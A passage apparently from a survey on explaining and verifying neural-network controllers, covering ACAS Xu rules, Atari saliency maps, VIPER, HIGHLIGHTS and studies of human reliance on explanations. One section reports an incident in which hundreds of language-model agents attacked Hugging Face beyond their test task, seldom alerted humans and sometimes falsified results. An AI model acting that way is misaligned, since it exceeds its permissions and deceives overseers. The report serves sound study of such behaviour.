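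Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, find regions by recording which ReLUs are on (above zero) and which are off. Inputs with the same pattern go through the same arithmetic. The brake controller has one ReLU, so it has two patterns:

- If the ReLU is off, a + b is at least 1 and y equals 1, so the pattern alone guarantees braking.
- If the ReLU is on, a + b is less than 1 and y equals a + b. The pattern alone is not enough, but together with the condition a + b ≥ 0.5 it guarantees braking.

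Together, these two cases cover every decision to brake.

In a deeper network, each ReLU's state adds one linear inequality to the rule if the pattern also includes all the nodes that feed into that ReLU. Gopinath and colleagues start with the full pattern of one input and remove states as long as a verifier can still prove the output. The resulting region is convex and has flat sides, but it may contain few inputs besides the original.

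Gopinath and colleagues therefore also look for patterns in a single layer, since one pattern can cover many such regions. They run the network on a dataset, record the states in that layer, and fit a decision tree that predicts the network's output from them. Each branch of the tree is a candidate rule, such as "if nodes 3 and 17 are on and node 20 is off, the advisory is clear of conflict". They then use a verifier to try to prove each rule. If it finds a counterexample, they add more of the layer's states to the rule and try again.

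### Verified rules for ACAS Xu

Gopinath and colleagues applied this method to one of the ACAS Xu networks, with 384,221 recorded inputs. One pattern in the fifth layer covered 109,417 inputs for which the advisory was "clear of conflict". They proved a strengthened version of this pattern within five minutes. They then derived rules about the original five inputs from the same pattern and proved 3,600 of them, averaging one minute each. These rules came from 5,532 recorded inputs, or about 1.5 inputs per rule, so they summarise very little.

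They are also hard to read. A pattern that includes all 50 nodes in each of the first five layers consists of 250 inequalities. To obtain something readable, Gopinath and colleagues looked for large boxes inside the regions, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. One box contains encounters in which the network should advise "clear of conflict":

| Condition | In flight terms |
|---|---|
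| ρ from 31,900 to 37,976 | The intruder is 5.25 to 6.25 nautical miles away |
| θ from 1.684 to 2.5133 | It is behind the left wing, 96 to 144 degrees from the nose |
| ψ = −2.83 | It is flying in almost the opposite direction |
| v (own) from 414.3 to 506.86 | The ownship is flying at 245 to 300 knots |
| v (int) = 300 | The intruder is flying at 178 knots |

The aircraft have already passed each other at a distance of several miles, so neither needs to turn. Specialists in the system confirmed that rules found this way were valid. But this rule applies only if the intruder's heading and speed exactly match the stated values, which almost never happens with real measurements. Gopinath and colleagues also calculated boxes for some common patterns that they could not prove within 12 hours, and they do not state whether this rule came from a proved pattern.

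They did prove a broader rule that engineers had written down in advance. The network advises "clear of conflict" whenever all of the following are true:

- The intruder is 36,000 to 60,760 feet away, to the left of the ownship and at least 40 degrees from its nose.
- The intruder's heading is within about half a degree of directly opposite.
- The ownship is flying at 900 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at 600 to 1,200.

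Reluplex takes about 31 minutes to prove this directly. Gopinath and colleagues instead proved that every such encounter produces a certain pattern in the fifth layer, and that this pattern always leads to "clear of conflict". Together, the two proofs took seven minutes. For another rule, a direct proof had not finished after 12 hours. They split the proof into many cases and checked these in parallel, and no job took much more than two hours. In this application, explaining the network's internal states made the network easier to verify.

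### Clusters as candidate regions

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) starts with the data instead of the ReLUs. It clusters inputs whose correct outputs are known, splitting clusters until all the inputs in each one have the same correct output. It then draws a region around each cluster's centre, with the members' average distance from the centre as the radius, and assumes that all inputs in this region should get the same output. For each wrong output, a verifier checks whether the network could rank it above the correct one anywhere in the region.

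Checking each wrong output separately is useful when some errors matter more than others. For example, an engineer may accept a network that sometimes mistakes a green traffic light for yellow but require proof that it never mistakes green for red.

For one ACAS Xu network, 2.66 million inputs produced 7,100 clusters with more than one member. Gopinath and colleagues checked the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours each:

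| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| No wrong advisory possible | 18 |
| Some wrong advisories ruled out, no answer on the others | 9 |
| No answer on any | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

These results do not account for four clusters. The network's developers suggested looking only for counterexamples in which the intruder's heading and both speeds matched nearby known inputs. Four of the six clusters still had such counterexamples. In certain encounters, the network advised a strong left turn when a strong right turn was correct. The specialists accepted these as real errors but thought them unimportant because they occurred at short range or on the border between two advisories. A regulator would probably want that judgement justified, since a wrong turn at short range leaves little time to correct it.

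Each of the 18 successful proofs covers only about 5% of the volume of its cluster's region. Gopinath and colleagues formed the clusters using straight-line distance, which gives spherical regions, but Reluplex can't handle that distance. They therefore verified a smaller region inside each sphere, in which the differences from the centre along the five inputs add up to at most the radius. If the data are unrepresentative, the network's output can also match a cluster's label where both are wrong.

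Images were much harder to prove safe. None of the ten densest clusters of handwritten digits was entirely safe, and in eight of them the verifier found counterexamples for every wrong digit.

### How far proofs scale

The deletion algorithm needs one check per feature. VeriX took 175 seconds to explain a digit, or about 0.2 seconds for each of the 784 pixels. At that rate, an image with a million pixels would take two and a half days, but each check would take longer because the network would be larger.

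Several later methods require less computation. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, which produces smaller explanations in less time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) explains a simplified version of the network and refines it as necessary, but notes that verifiers are still too limited for state-of-the-art models. De Palma and colleagues check features in batches and reuse the case splits from earlier checks.

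De Palma and colleagues also changed what counts as an explanation. Usually, if the verifier runs out of time on a feature, that feature stays in the explanation, even though the feature may be irrelevant. For a digit network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the resulting explanation covered much of the picture. They instead divide the features into those the verifier proved irrelevant, those for which it found a counterexample, and those it could not decide. For the same image, the features with counterexamples formed a small group of pixels that suggested how to turn the digit into another one.

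This is a large advance over the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network. But the digit network came from research on certified training, which makes networks easier to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to explain. Digit images are also small and simple.

*FAME* (2026) reports smaller explanations and shorter run times than VeriX+. It also gives what it describes as the first abstract formal explanations of a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Exact methods are too slow at this size, so abstract explanations use approximate bounds. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may include pixels that an exact method would remove.

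When engineers can't prove that a pattern always leads to the stated output, they can require that it do so with at least a certain probability, as Gopinath and colleagues suggest. On a larger digit network, Gopinath and colleagues skipped the proofs and tested patterns on 5,000 images. When they used the patterns that were right at least 98% of the time to classify digits early, overall accuracy fell only from 99.43% to 99.03%. Like the probabilistic explanations of Koriche and Bounia and of Bassan, Huang and Katz, this approach allows exceptions, which may include a rare, dangerous encounter.

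### From the network to the whole system

A proof about a network covers only the step from its inputs to its output. A verifier can prove that the brake controller brakes whenever a + b is at least 0.5, but the car can still hit an obstacle if the sensors respond late or the road is icy. Similarly, the ACAS Xu rules depend on correct measurements of distance and angles, and they don't guarantee that the aircraft will stay apart after the turn.

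*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes using the verified regions from DeepSafe as one part of a larger proof. For any input in a verified region, the network is guaranteed to produce a certain output, and engineers can rely on this when they verify the rest of the system. They need another argument for every input outside those regions. For ACAS Xu, that would mean every input outside the few clusters that the verifier could settle.

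*On the role of explainability and uncertainty in ensuring safety* (Falconmore, 2022) uses Optimal Robust Explanations to give guarantees for single decisions. For a driving controller trained in a simulator, the thesis separately calculates bounds on the safety of the entire system. These bounds account for the car's motion as well as the network's decisions, but they hold only with high probability.

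## How are controllers that act over many steps explained?

A collision avoidance network advises a right turn because of where the two aircraft would otherwise be half a minute later. The methods described so far explain a decision by the input at one moment, so they leave out the future outcomes the decision is meant to bring about or avoid. Each action also affects the controller's later inputs, so a small error can lead to situations the controller has never encountered.

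Researchers call a controller that acts over many steps an agent. The situation it is in is a state, its rule from states to actions is its policy, and one run from start to finish is an episode. Many agents come from reinforcement learning, which EASA proposes to cover in Issue 03 of its guidance. Training steers the agent towards actions with a high Q-value, which is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s:

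Q(s, a) = R(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

R(s) is the reward in the present state, P is the probability of each possible next state s′, and V(s′) is the expected total reward from s′ if the agent follows its policy. The scores in the ACAS Xu table are of this kind, since each advisory's score takes later advisories into account. *I Don't Think So* (2021) gives the example of a car that reaches its motorway exit. Staying on the motorway would mean a long detour, but the camera image at that moment doesn't show the detour.

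An explanation can cover a single step, an episode or the whole policy. An investigator who wants to explain an episode that ended in a crash has to find the step that mattered, which may have come long before the impact. Suppose that at one step the best action has a Q-value of 80, the agent chooses an action with a Q-value of 50, and the next state has a value of 45. If there is no reward at that step, the choice lowered the expected return by 30 and bad luck lowered it by another 5. The agent normally picks the action it rates highest, so its own Q-values would usually show no loss from the choice. The investigator needs independent estimates, for example from replaying the episode many times in a simulator with different actions at that step.

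### Saliency maps of game agents

Much of the research on explaining single steps uses Atari video games from the 1970s and 1980s, because an agent sees the same screen as a human player. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, adapted occlusion to these agents. They blurred a small area of the screen instead of covering it, and measured how much the agent's scores for its possible actions changed:

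saliency = ½ ‖scores(original) − scores(blurred)‖².

They tested every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80 × 80 screen took 256 runs. They made separate maps for the part of each agent that chose actions (the actor) and the part that estimated future reward (the critic).

In Pong, where two players hit a ball back and forth, the agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time with a shot the opponent could not return. Saliency maps showed that before this shot, the actor responded almost entirely to its own paddle and hardly at all to the ball. Since the opponent and the ball always move the same way in the same circumstances, the agent had probably learned a fixed sequence of moves that would fail against anyone else. Greydanus and colleagues had thought, from watching it play, that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

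To test the method on agents whose reasons they knew, Greydanus and colleagues added pixels to the top of the screen that revealed an expert's next move. They trained one group of agents with these hints and a control group with random pixels in the same place. People could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps showed that the first group relied on the hints. In a survey of 31 students, 35.5% correctly judged the control agent to be more robust before seeing the maps, and 58.1% did so afterward.

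The maps also helped explain poor play. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents ignored the ghosts they were supposed to avoid, so Greydanus and colleagues checked the reward and found no penalty for being caught by a ghost. An engineer whose driving agent ignores cyclists could look for a similar missing penalty.

### What happened when researchers tested such explanations

A saliency map shows which parts of an image an agent is sensitive to, but people tend to treat it as an explanation of the agent's strategy. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed a reason for the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experimental evidence.

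Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own agents. They used versions of Atari games in which they could move objects and change the score, so the altered screens were ones the game could produce.

| What the maps suggested | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In Breakout, the agent recognises a tunnel through the wall of bricks and aims the ball at it | Move the bricks sideways, in some tests with the ball and paddle | The saliency of the tunnel depended strongly on its position |
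| In Amidar, a maze game, the agent uses the displayed score to find its way | Fix, reset, randomise or count down the score | The agent earned less, but the maps hardly changed |
| In Amidar, the agent watches for enemies that come close | Move enemies nearer or further away | Saliency was almost unrelated to distance (correlations between −0.06 and 0.04) |

The score experiment is the most informative of the three. Changing the score often led to an early death, so the maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent's behavior. But the maps looked much the same whether a change did a lot of harm or little, so they didn't show how the agent used the score.

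The other two experiments measured saliency rather than behaviour. If the tunnel's saliency disappears when the tunnel moves, the agent may not recognise tunnels in general, or the map may fail to show that it does. Checking whether the agent still sends the ball towards the moved tunnel would be a more direct test. Atrey and colleagues also used only one training method and two games, so their results don't establish how often such explanations fail. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and experiments to test them.

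### Splitting the reward into parts

Saliency maps leave out the future altogether. Reward decomposition, which Atrey and colleagues credit to Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019), explains an action by the kinds of reward the agent expects from it. Designers usually add up several goals to get the reward. If the agent learns a separate Q-value for each goal c, the total is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

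For a car that approaches its exit in heavy traffic, the values might be:

| Part of the reward | Change lanes now | Stay in lane | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey time | −2 | −12 | +10 |
| Collision risk | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Comfort | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | −7 | −13 | +6 |

The car changes lanes because the expected time saving outweighs the added risk and discomfort. An engineer may think this is a bad trade-off, and can calculate that the car would stay in its lane if collisions counted more than three times as much, assuming the car's later decisions stayed the same.

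The designers have to build the separate Q-values into the agent, so the method cannot be used on an existing network with a single output. The Q-values are also predictions, so if the agent underestimates the risk of a collision, the table will repeat that mistake and the lane change will look more reasonable than it is.

### VIPER: a tree in place of the network

Engineers can explain a whole policy by fitting a decision tree to the network, as they would for a classifier. But a tree that copies the network in 99% of recorded states may still perform badly, because its first mistake can take it to a state the network never visits. The records contain no examples of what to do there, so more mistakes follow. The DAGGER algorithm addresses this by letting the copy act and recording what the network would have done in each state the copy reaches.

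Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a weight for the importance of each state. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Run the network for several episodes and record each state with the network's action.
2. Draw a sample from the records in which each state appears in proportion to V(s) − min Q(s, a), the difference between following the network and taking the worst possible action.
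3. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
4. Run the tree for several episodes, and add the states it reaches to the records, along with the actions the network would take there.
5. Repeat from step 2, and return the tree that performs best.

On a straight road, the worst action might lower the car's score by 0.1 points, while missing the exit lowers it by 10. The exit then gets a hundred times the weight of each moment on the straight road, so the tree uses its branches for the decisions that most affect the score.

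Bastani and colleagues also constructed an example in which plain fidelity, which counts how often a policy agrees with the best policy, favors the worse of two policies. The first policy differs from the best policy only in the state where the best policy collects its reward, so the first policy earns nothing. The second differs in almost every state but earns nearly the maximum reward.

For Atari Pong, VIPER ran for 80 rounds of 10 episodes. Its input was a short list of numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, rather than the screen. The resulting tree had 769 nodes and a perfect score, while DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. A tree with 3 nodes was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. The tree for a simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly lower than the network (4,014 against 4,189).

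The main purpose of the trees was to make proofs easier. In Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far each of five states could change before the tree chose a different action. This took under 2.9 seconds per state. For a neural network trained on the same game, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out on the fifth after an hour.

Bastani and colleagues proved more about a simplified version of Pong, in which a single paddle has to keep a ball in play. A network got a perfect score in 50 test games, and a tree with 31 nodes also played perfectly. Since the ball moves by simple rules, they could write the game and the tree as one set of formulas and have a solver check whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen could ever get past the paddle. The check showed that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle sometimes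 moved back and forth and missed it. They repaired the tree by adding a branch for this case, and the solver then proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked.

The original network did not make this mistake, so anyone who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly blamed the network. The proof about the repaired tree also does not apply to the network. The proof is useful if the tree replaces the network as the controller, because then the tree needs no separate explanation and its fidelity to the network no longer matters.

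People may still be unable to understand such a tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's deep trees are too large for people to simulate. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are smaller than DAGGER's but still not the best possible compromise between size and performance.

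### HIGHLIGHTS: selected episodes

People can also learn about a policy by watching the agent, but nobody has time to watch thousands of hours of mostly uneventful driving. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select short clips of the moments that matter most. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the formula for the importance of a state:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

This equals VIPER's weight if the agent always chooses the action with the highest Q-value. The algorithm runs the agent in a simulator and calculates the importance of each state. If a state is more important than the least important one in the summary, it replaces that one. The clip also includes the states just before and after, so that viewers can see what led to the situation and what followed.

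The most important moments are often very similar, so a summary might show the same exit five times. To avoid this, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. Amir and Amir found that people judged agents' abilities more accurately from HIGHLIGHTS summaries than from baseline summaries, and rated the HIGHLIGHTS summaries more helpful. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved their judgements further.

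However, the formula uses the worst possible action, even if no sensible driver would consider it. Some invented Q-values show the effect:

| State | Best action | Second-best | Worst | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | −5 | −5.1 | −5.2 | 0.2 |
| Motorway exit | −5 | −15 | −16 | 11 |
| Narrow bridge | −5 | −5.1 | −1,000 | 995 |

Steering off the bridge would be a disaster, so every moment there counts as extremely important, although the car only has to drive straight. If engineers subtracted the second-best value instead of the worst, the exit would rank first, with 10 points against 0.1. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that researchers define importance differently for different environments. It also combines the clips with reward decomposition, so viewers can learn both what the agent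 did and what it expected to gain.

A more serious problem for safety is that the Q-values usually come from the agent itself. If the agent has not learned that black ice is dangerous, its Q-values on ice will all be similar, and the summary will leave out the situation an engineer most needs to see. Independent values from a simulator would help here too, but only if the simulated episodes include ice. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Rupprecht and colleagues that can show a situation before it occurs. It uses a generative model to create states that meet a goal set by the user, such as states where every action has a low value.

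Summaries of two agents can also look alike even if one agent is much better than the other. *I Don't Think So* explains that both agents may assign high importance to the same moments, such as reaching a goal or escaping danger, and act the same way in them. It therefore proposes summarizing the states where the two agents disagree. This seems particularly useful when an engineer has retrained a controller and wants to know what has changed.

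All these summaries leave viewers to find the pattern themselves. *From Actions to Words* instead summarises a policy in writing, and compares this approach with HIGHLIGHTS in a user study. A sentence such as "it brakes late on wet roads" is quicker to absorb than a dozen clips. It also makes a claim about a group of states, which engineers can test on new episodes. Inverse reinforcement learning, another method in the survey, looks for a reward function that would account for the behaviour in a set of episodes, but several reward functions usually fit. A car that always slows down near schools may have learned to protect children or to avoid speed cameras, and these goals would lead to different behaviour only at a school without cameras.

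### One output of a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a language-model agent, this text can include commands. Software runs the commands and adds the results to the model's input, and this cycle can repeat for hours or days. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is evidence of why the agent acted, but it needs to be checked like any other explanation, because it can leave out or misrepresent what led to the action.

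*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) narrowed over 14,000 papers to about 2,000 relevant ones on explaining language models. Outside language processing, nearly half of the papers used explanations in natural language, while methods that examine a model's internal parts were rare. The paper classifies attributions and written explanations as local, and most methods for studying a model's internals as global.

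Attribution graphs, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2025, don't fit this division, because they look inside a model to explain one output. The difficulty is that a single node in a language model often responds to many unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers therefore built a replacement model:

1. They trained a substitute for certain blocks of nodes in every layer. It has many more units than the original, but only a few are active at a time. They call these units features (which are internal, unlike the input features in earlier sections).
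2. For one prompt, they recorded the active features. They also fixed the model's attention pattern, which determines how information moves between tokens, and added correction terms for whatever the substitute got wrong. With these, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
3. They calculated the direct influence of each active feature on every later one as the feature's activation times the weight that connects the two.
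4. They removed weak connections, gave the remaining features names based on the texts that activate them, and grouped similar ones.

In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" led to features for Texas, and these, together with features for capitals, led to the answer "Austin". To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

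The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Part of the problem is that the substitute doesn't fully match the original model. In a smaller research model, the substitute without correction terms predicted the same next token as the original only about half of the time. The correction terms make up the difference, but people can't interpret them, so a path that leads back to one ends without an explanation. The method also takes the attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

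Agents add the problem of choosing which token to explain. A graph could show why a model wrote a particular file name in a command, but the decision to look for such a file may have come thousands of tokens earlier.

### Many outputs of a language model

An attribution graph of one output relies on feature names that describe many inputs. People name a feature "Texas" after looking at the texts from a large dataset that activate it, and the name is a claim about all of those texts. If the feature also responds to cowboy films, the graph will be misleading whenever the prompt is about one.

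Researchers can also look for a direction, a combination of internal values that distinguishes two groups of inputs. A simple way is to subtract the averages:

d = average internal values on group A − average internal values on group B.

Suppose an agent refused the requests in group A and carried out those in group B. The engineer can then measure how far the agent's internal values for a new request lie in direction d. If most of the refused requests were also longer, d may partly represent length. To check, the engineer can compare requests of equal length, or add d to the internal values during a harmless request and see whether the agent refuses.

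The most accessible record of an agent's behaviour is its transcript, which contains its commands, their results and often its written reasoning. Engineers can have another language model summarise or label each transcript, then cluster the summaries or count the labels. As with clustering a vision network's failures, a shared feature may not be the cause. The language model's labels can also be wrong.

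### The motives of a population of agents

In July 2026, about 700 language-model agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why. For their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which included the agents' written reasoning.

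To find out why agents joined the attack, they took the 100 agents that started during the busiest hour. They then had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, label every motive that appeared in each transcript:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the program that scored the test, or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
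| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labels add up to 367, so a typical transcript had three or four. The labelling agents also chose one main motive for each transcript. The main motive was understanding the scoring program in around 60% of cases and finding solutions or earlier attempts in roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues caution that these two motives were often hard to separate, and that they had no time to check the labels carefully. They also found that many agents had no clear idea how their attack would help and simply hoped to find something useful.

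With 100 transcripts, chance alone would shift these figures by up to about ten percentage points either way, if the transcripts were a random sample. But they all come from one hour, so agents that began the attack or joined late may have had other motives. Mistakes in labelling could matter more. The share of agents that receive a label is

p × (rate of correct detection) + (1 − p) × (rate of false alarms),

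where p is the true share. Suppose the labelling agents detected 60% of the agents that wanted to help others and wrongly labelled 5% of the rest. A count of 21 would then mean a true share of about 29%. With 90% detection and 15% false alarms, it would mean only 8%. To find out which is closer, people would have to label a random sample of the transcripts themselves.

Wijk and colleagues give reasons to expect such mistakes. They spot-checked the labelling agents' work where they could, but it ran to well over a thousand pages, and some errors went unnoticed for a while. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make motives seem more reasonable than they were. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, where it made up about 5% of the agents, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it deliberately misled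 them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained results that agents had falsified, although the ones they found were small, obvious tests.

Some of Wijk and colleagues' conclusions need less evidence than others. A few clear passages are enough to show that some agents knew the attack was outside their task, and the researchers found strong evidence of this after running classifiers on only 10 to 30 transcripts. They also concluded that agents almost never considered alerting a human, because a search of all the transcripts found only three to six examples. That conclusion depends on how many examples the search missed.

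Even correct labels would not prove that interest in the scoring program caused agents to join. Over 90% of the agents active on their shared message board at the time took part, and the few that stayed out may have been just as interested in the program. A direct test would rerun the same model from the point where it joined, but with the scoring program's code already in its input. If it still attacked Hugging Face, the search for that code would not be the whole explanation. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either.

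## Do explanations help people catch wrong decisions?

Even when an explanation pleases operators, wins their trust and helps them understand a system, they may still follow the system's advice when it is wrong. Safety depends mainly on whether they reject wrong advice while still following right advice. Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance and ignoring right advice under-reliance.

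| Outcome | Usual measure | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ratings of how helpful the explanation is | Whether people use it at all |
| Trust | Ratings of confidence in the system, or how often people take its advice | Whether they also take more of its wrong advice |
| Understanding | How well people predict the system's output | Whether they notice that an output is wrong |
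| Correct overruling | Share of wrong advice rejected, next to the share of right advice followed | Whether they would do the same at work |

Many experiments report only how often people reach the right answer, which combines two abilities:

accuracy = p × F + (1 − p) × C.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they corrected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop small enough to be chance. If 80% of the advice were right, people's accuracy would rise from 63.9% to 67.2%, although they corrected no more errors than before. With a system that is right 99% of the time, accuracy depends almost entirely on how often people follow right advice, so a trial could report an improvement even if people caught fewer of the rare errors.

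### Early experiments

Early experiments gave little support to the view of McDermid and colleagues that experts need an explanation for each input at the moment of decision. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people who decided alone, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. Predictions tended to improve people's decisions. People could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent, but explanations made no significant difference to how well they did so.

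In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its estimates. Those who saw the weights of a small model were better at predicting its output. But people who saw the weights were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. An unfaithful explanation can't have caused this, because the weights describe a linear model exactly. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from noticing that an apartment was unusual.

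Bansal and colleagues, also in 2021, gave people an AI's advice on the tone of reviews and on questions from a law school entrance test. They chose an AI that was about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other. The advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

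In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (JAMA, 2023), 457 hospital clinicians used written cases and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that a prediction was based on. For a biased model, these parts could be irrelevant to the diagnosis, which gave clinicians a chance to notice the fault.

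| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points that the biased models cost, and that difference could be chance.

### The evidence combined

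*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. Its measure is the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|
| Advice with explanations against no advice | 0.52 |
| Advice with explanations against advice alone | 0.09 |
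| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
| The same, with some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| The same, with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations does better than about 54% of people who receive only the advice, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. Better studies found smaller benefits. The effect was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences were not significant.

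The meta-analysis measures accuracy, so it can't separate F from C. Some groups without explanations saw a confidence score, which may have helped them and made explanations look less useful.

A confidence score may help people catch wrong decisions as much as an explanation does. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an earlier study in which explanations of single predictions did not significantly improve performance over confidence scores alone. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations hardly changed how well people matched their reliance to whether the AI was correct, while showing the AI's confidence improved this significantly. EASA already asks applicants to have the system indicate its confidence. However, a confidence score doesn't help people catch a wrong decision when the network's confidence in it is high.

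People may find explanations helpful even when the explanations do not change their decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 participants, who rated the AI's explanations as more helpful than no explanation. Yet the groups did not differ in over-reliance on the AI or in reliance overall. One participant described spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations, but this did not happen often enough to change the overall results. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which seems to describe the same experiment, interprets the findings more favourably. Earlier fact-checking studies found that fluent summaries could persuade people of false conclusions. The explanations in this experiment quoted the relevant evidence and did not have that effect, perhaps because readers could see where the argument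 was weak.

### Air traffic controllers

Most of these participants had no professional experience of the task, but two European projects, MAHALO and ARTIMATION, tested explanations with professional air traffic controllers. Both used conflicts, in which aircraft will come too close unless a controller changes the heading or altitude of one.

In the MAHALO trial, 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden received advice in three forms. The simplest showed the new heading as a line, the second added a diagram of the unsafe speeds and headings, and the third also added text stating how far apart the advice would keep the aircraft. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues expected controllers to view the advice more favourably when it came with more information. They found no significant overall effect, and controllers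 tended to view the advice less favourably when given more information.

The reason seems to be that controllers could now compare the planned separation with the one they preferred. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers who usually chose a similar separation changed the advised one by a median of 0 nautical miles, while those with different habits changed it by a median of 2.57. Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should help controllers judge whether advice suits the situation, and that understanding advice better does not necessarily mean accepting it more. The trial did not include deliberately wrong advice, so it measured whether controllers agreed with the advice, not whether they caught errors. The explanations also described what the advice would achieve, not how a network had arrived at it.

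In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues report an ARTIMATION test with 21 people (11 experts and 10 students close to finishing their training). Participants saw solutions from a genetic algorithm, a program that improves a set of candidate solutions over many rounds. One display showed only the solution, a second added a heatmap of safe and dangerous paths, and a third presented the solution as a sequence of pictures with alternatives.

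All 11 experts preferred the display without an explanation, as did six of the students. They said it was clearer and let them decide faster, and that the heatmap could hide important information on the radar screen. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the displays. The trial recorded opinions and brain activity, so it does not show which display would best help people notice a bad solution. In the discussions afterwards, participants thought the fuller explanations would be more useful in training or planning, when there is time to study them.

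A smaller study comes closer to testing error detection. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two programs direct simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft that each program treated as relevant to its next decision. Controllers noticed that one program, Hawk, treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk, although their speeds differed by only 12 knots, so they could diagnose the program as too cautious. They found the other program, Falcon, harder to interpret because it displayed complete plans for many aircraft at once.

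These findings are preliminary because the study had no group without the display, and neither program is a neural network (Hawk follows rules and Falcon uses optimisation). Still, the display used a concept from the controllers' own work, and they could check each marked aircraft against the traffic in front of them.

### Answers that are quick to check

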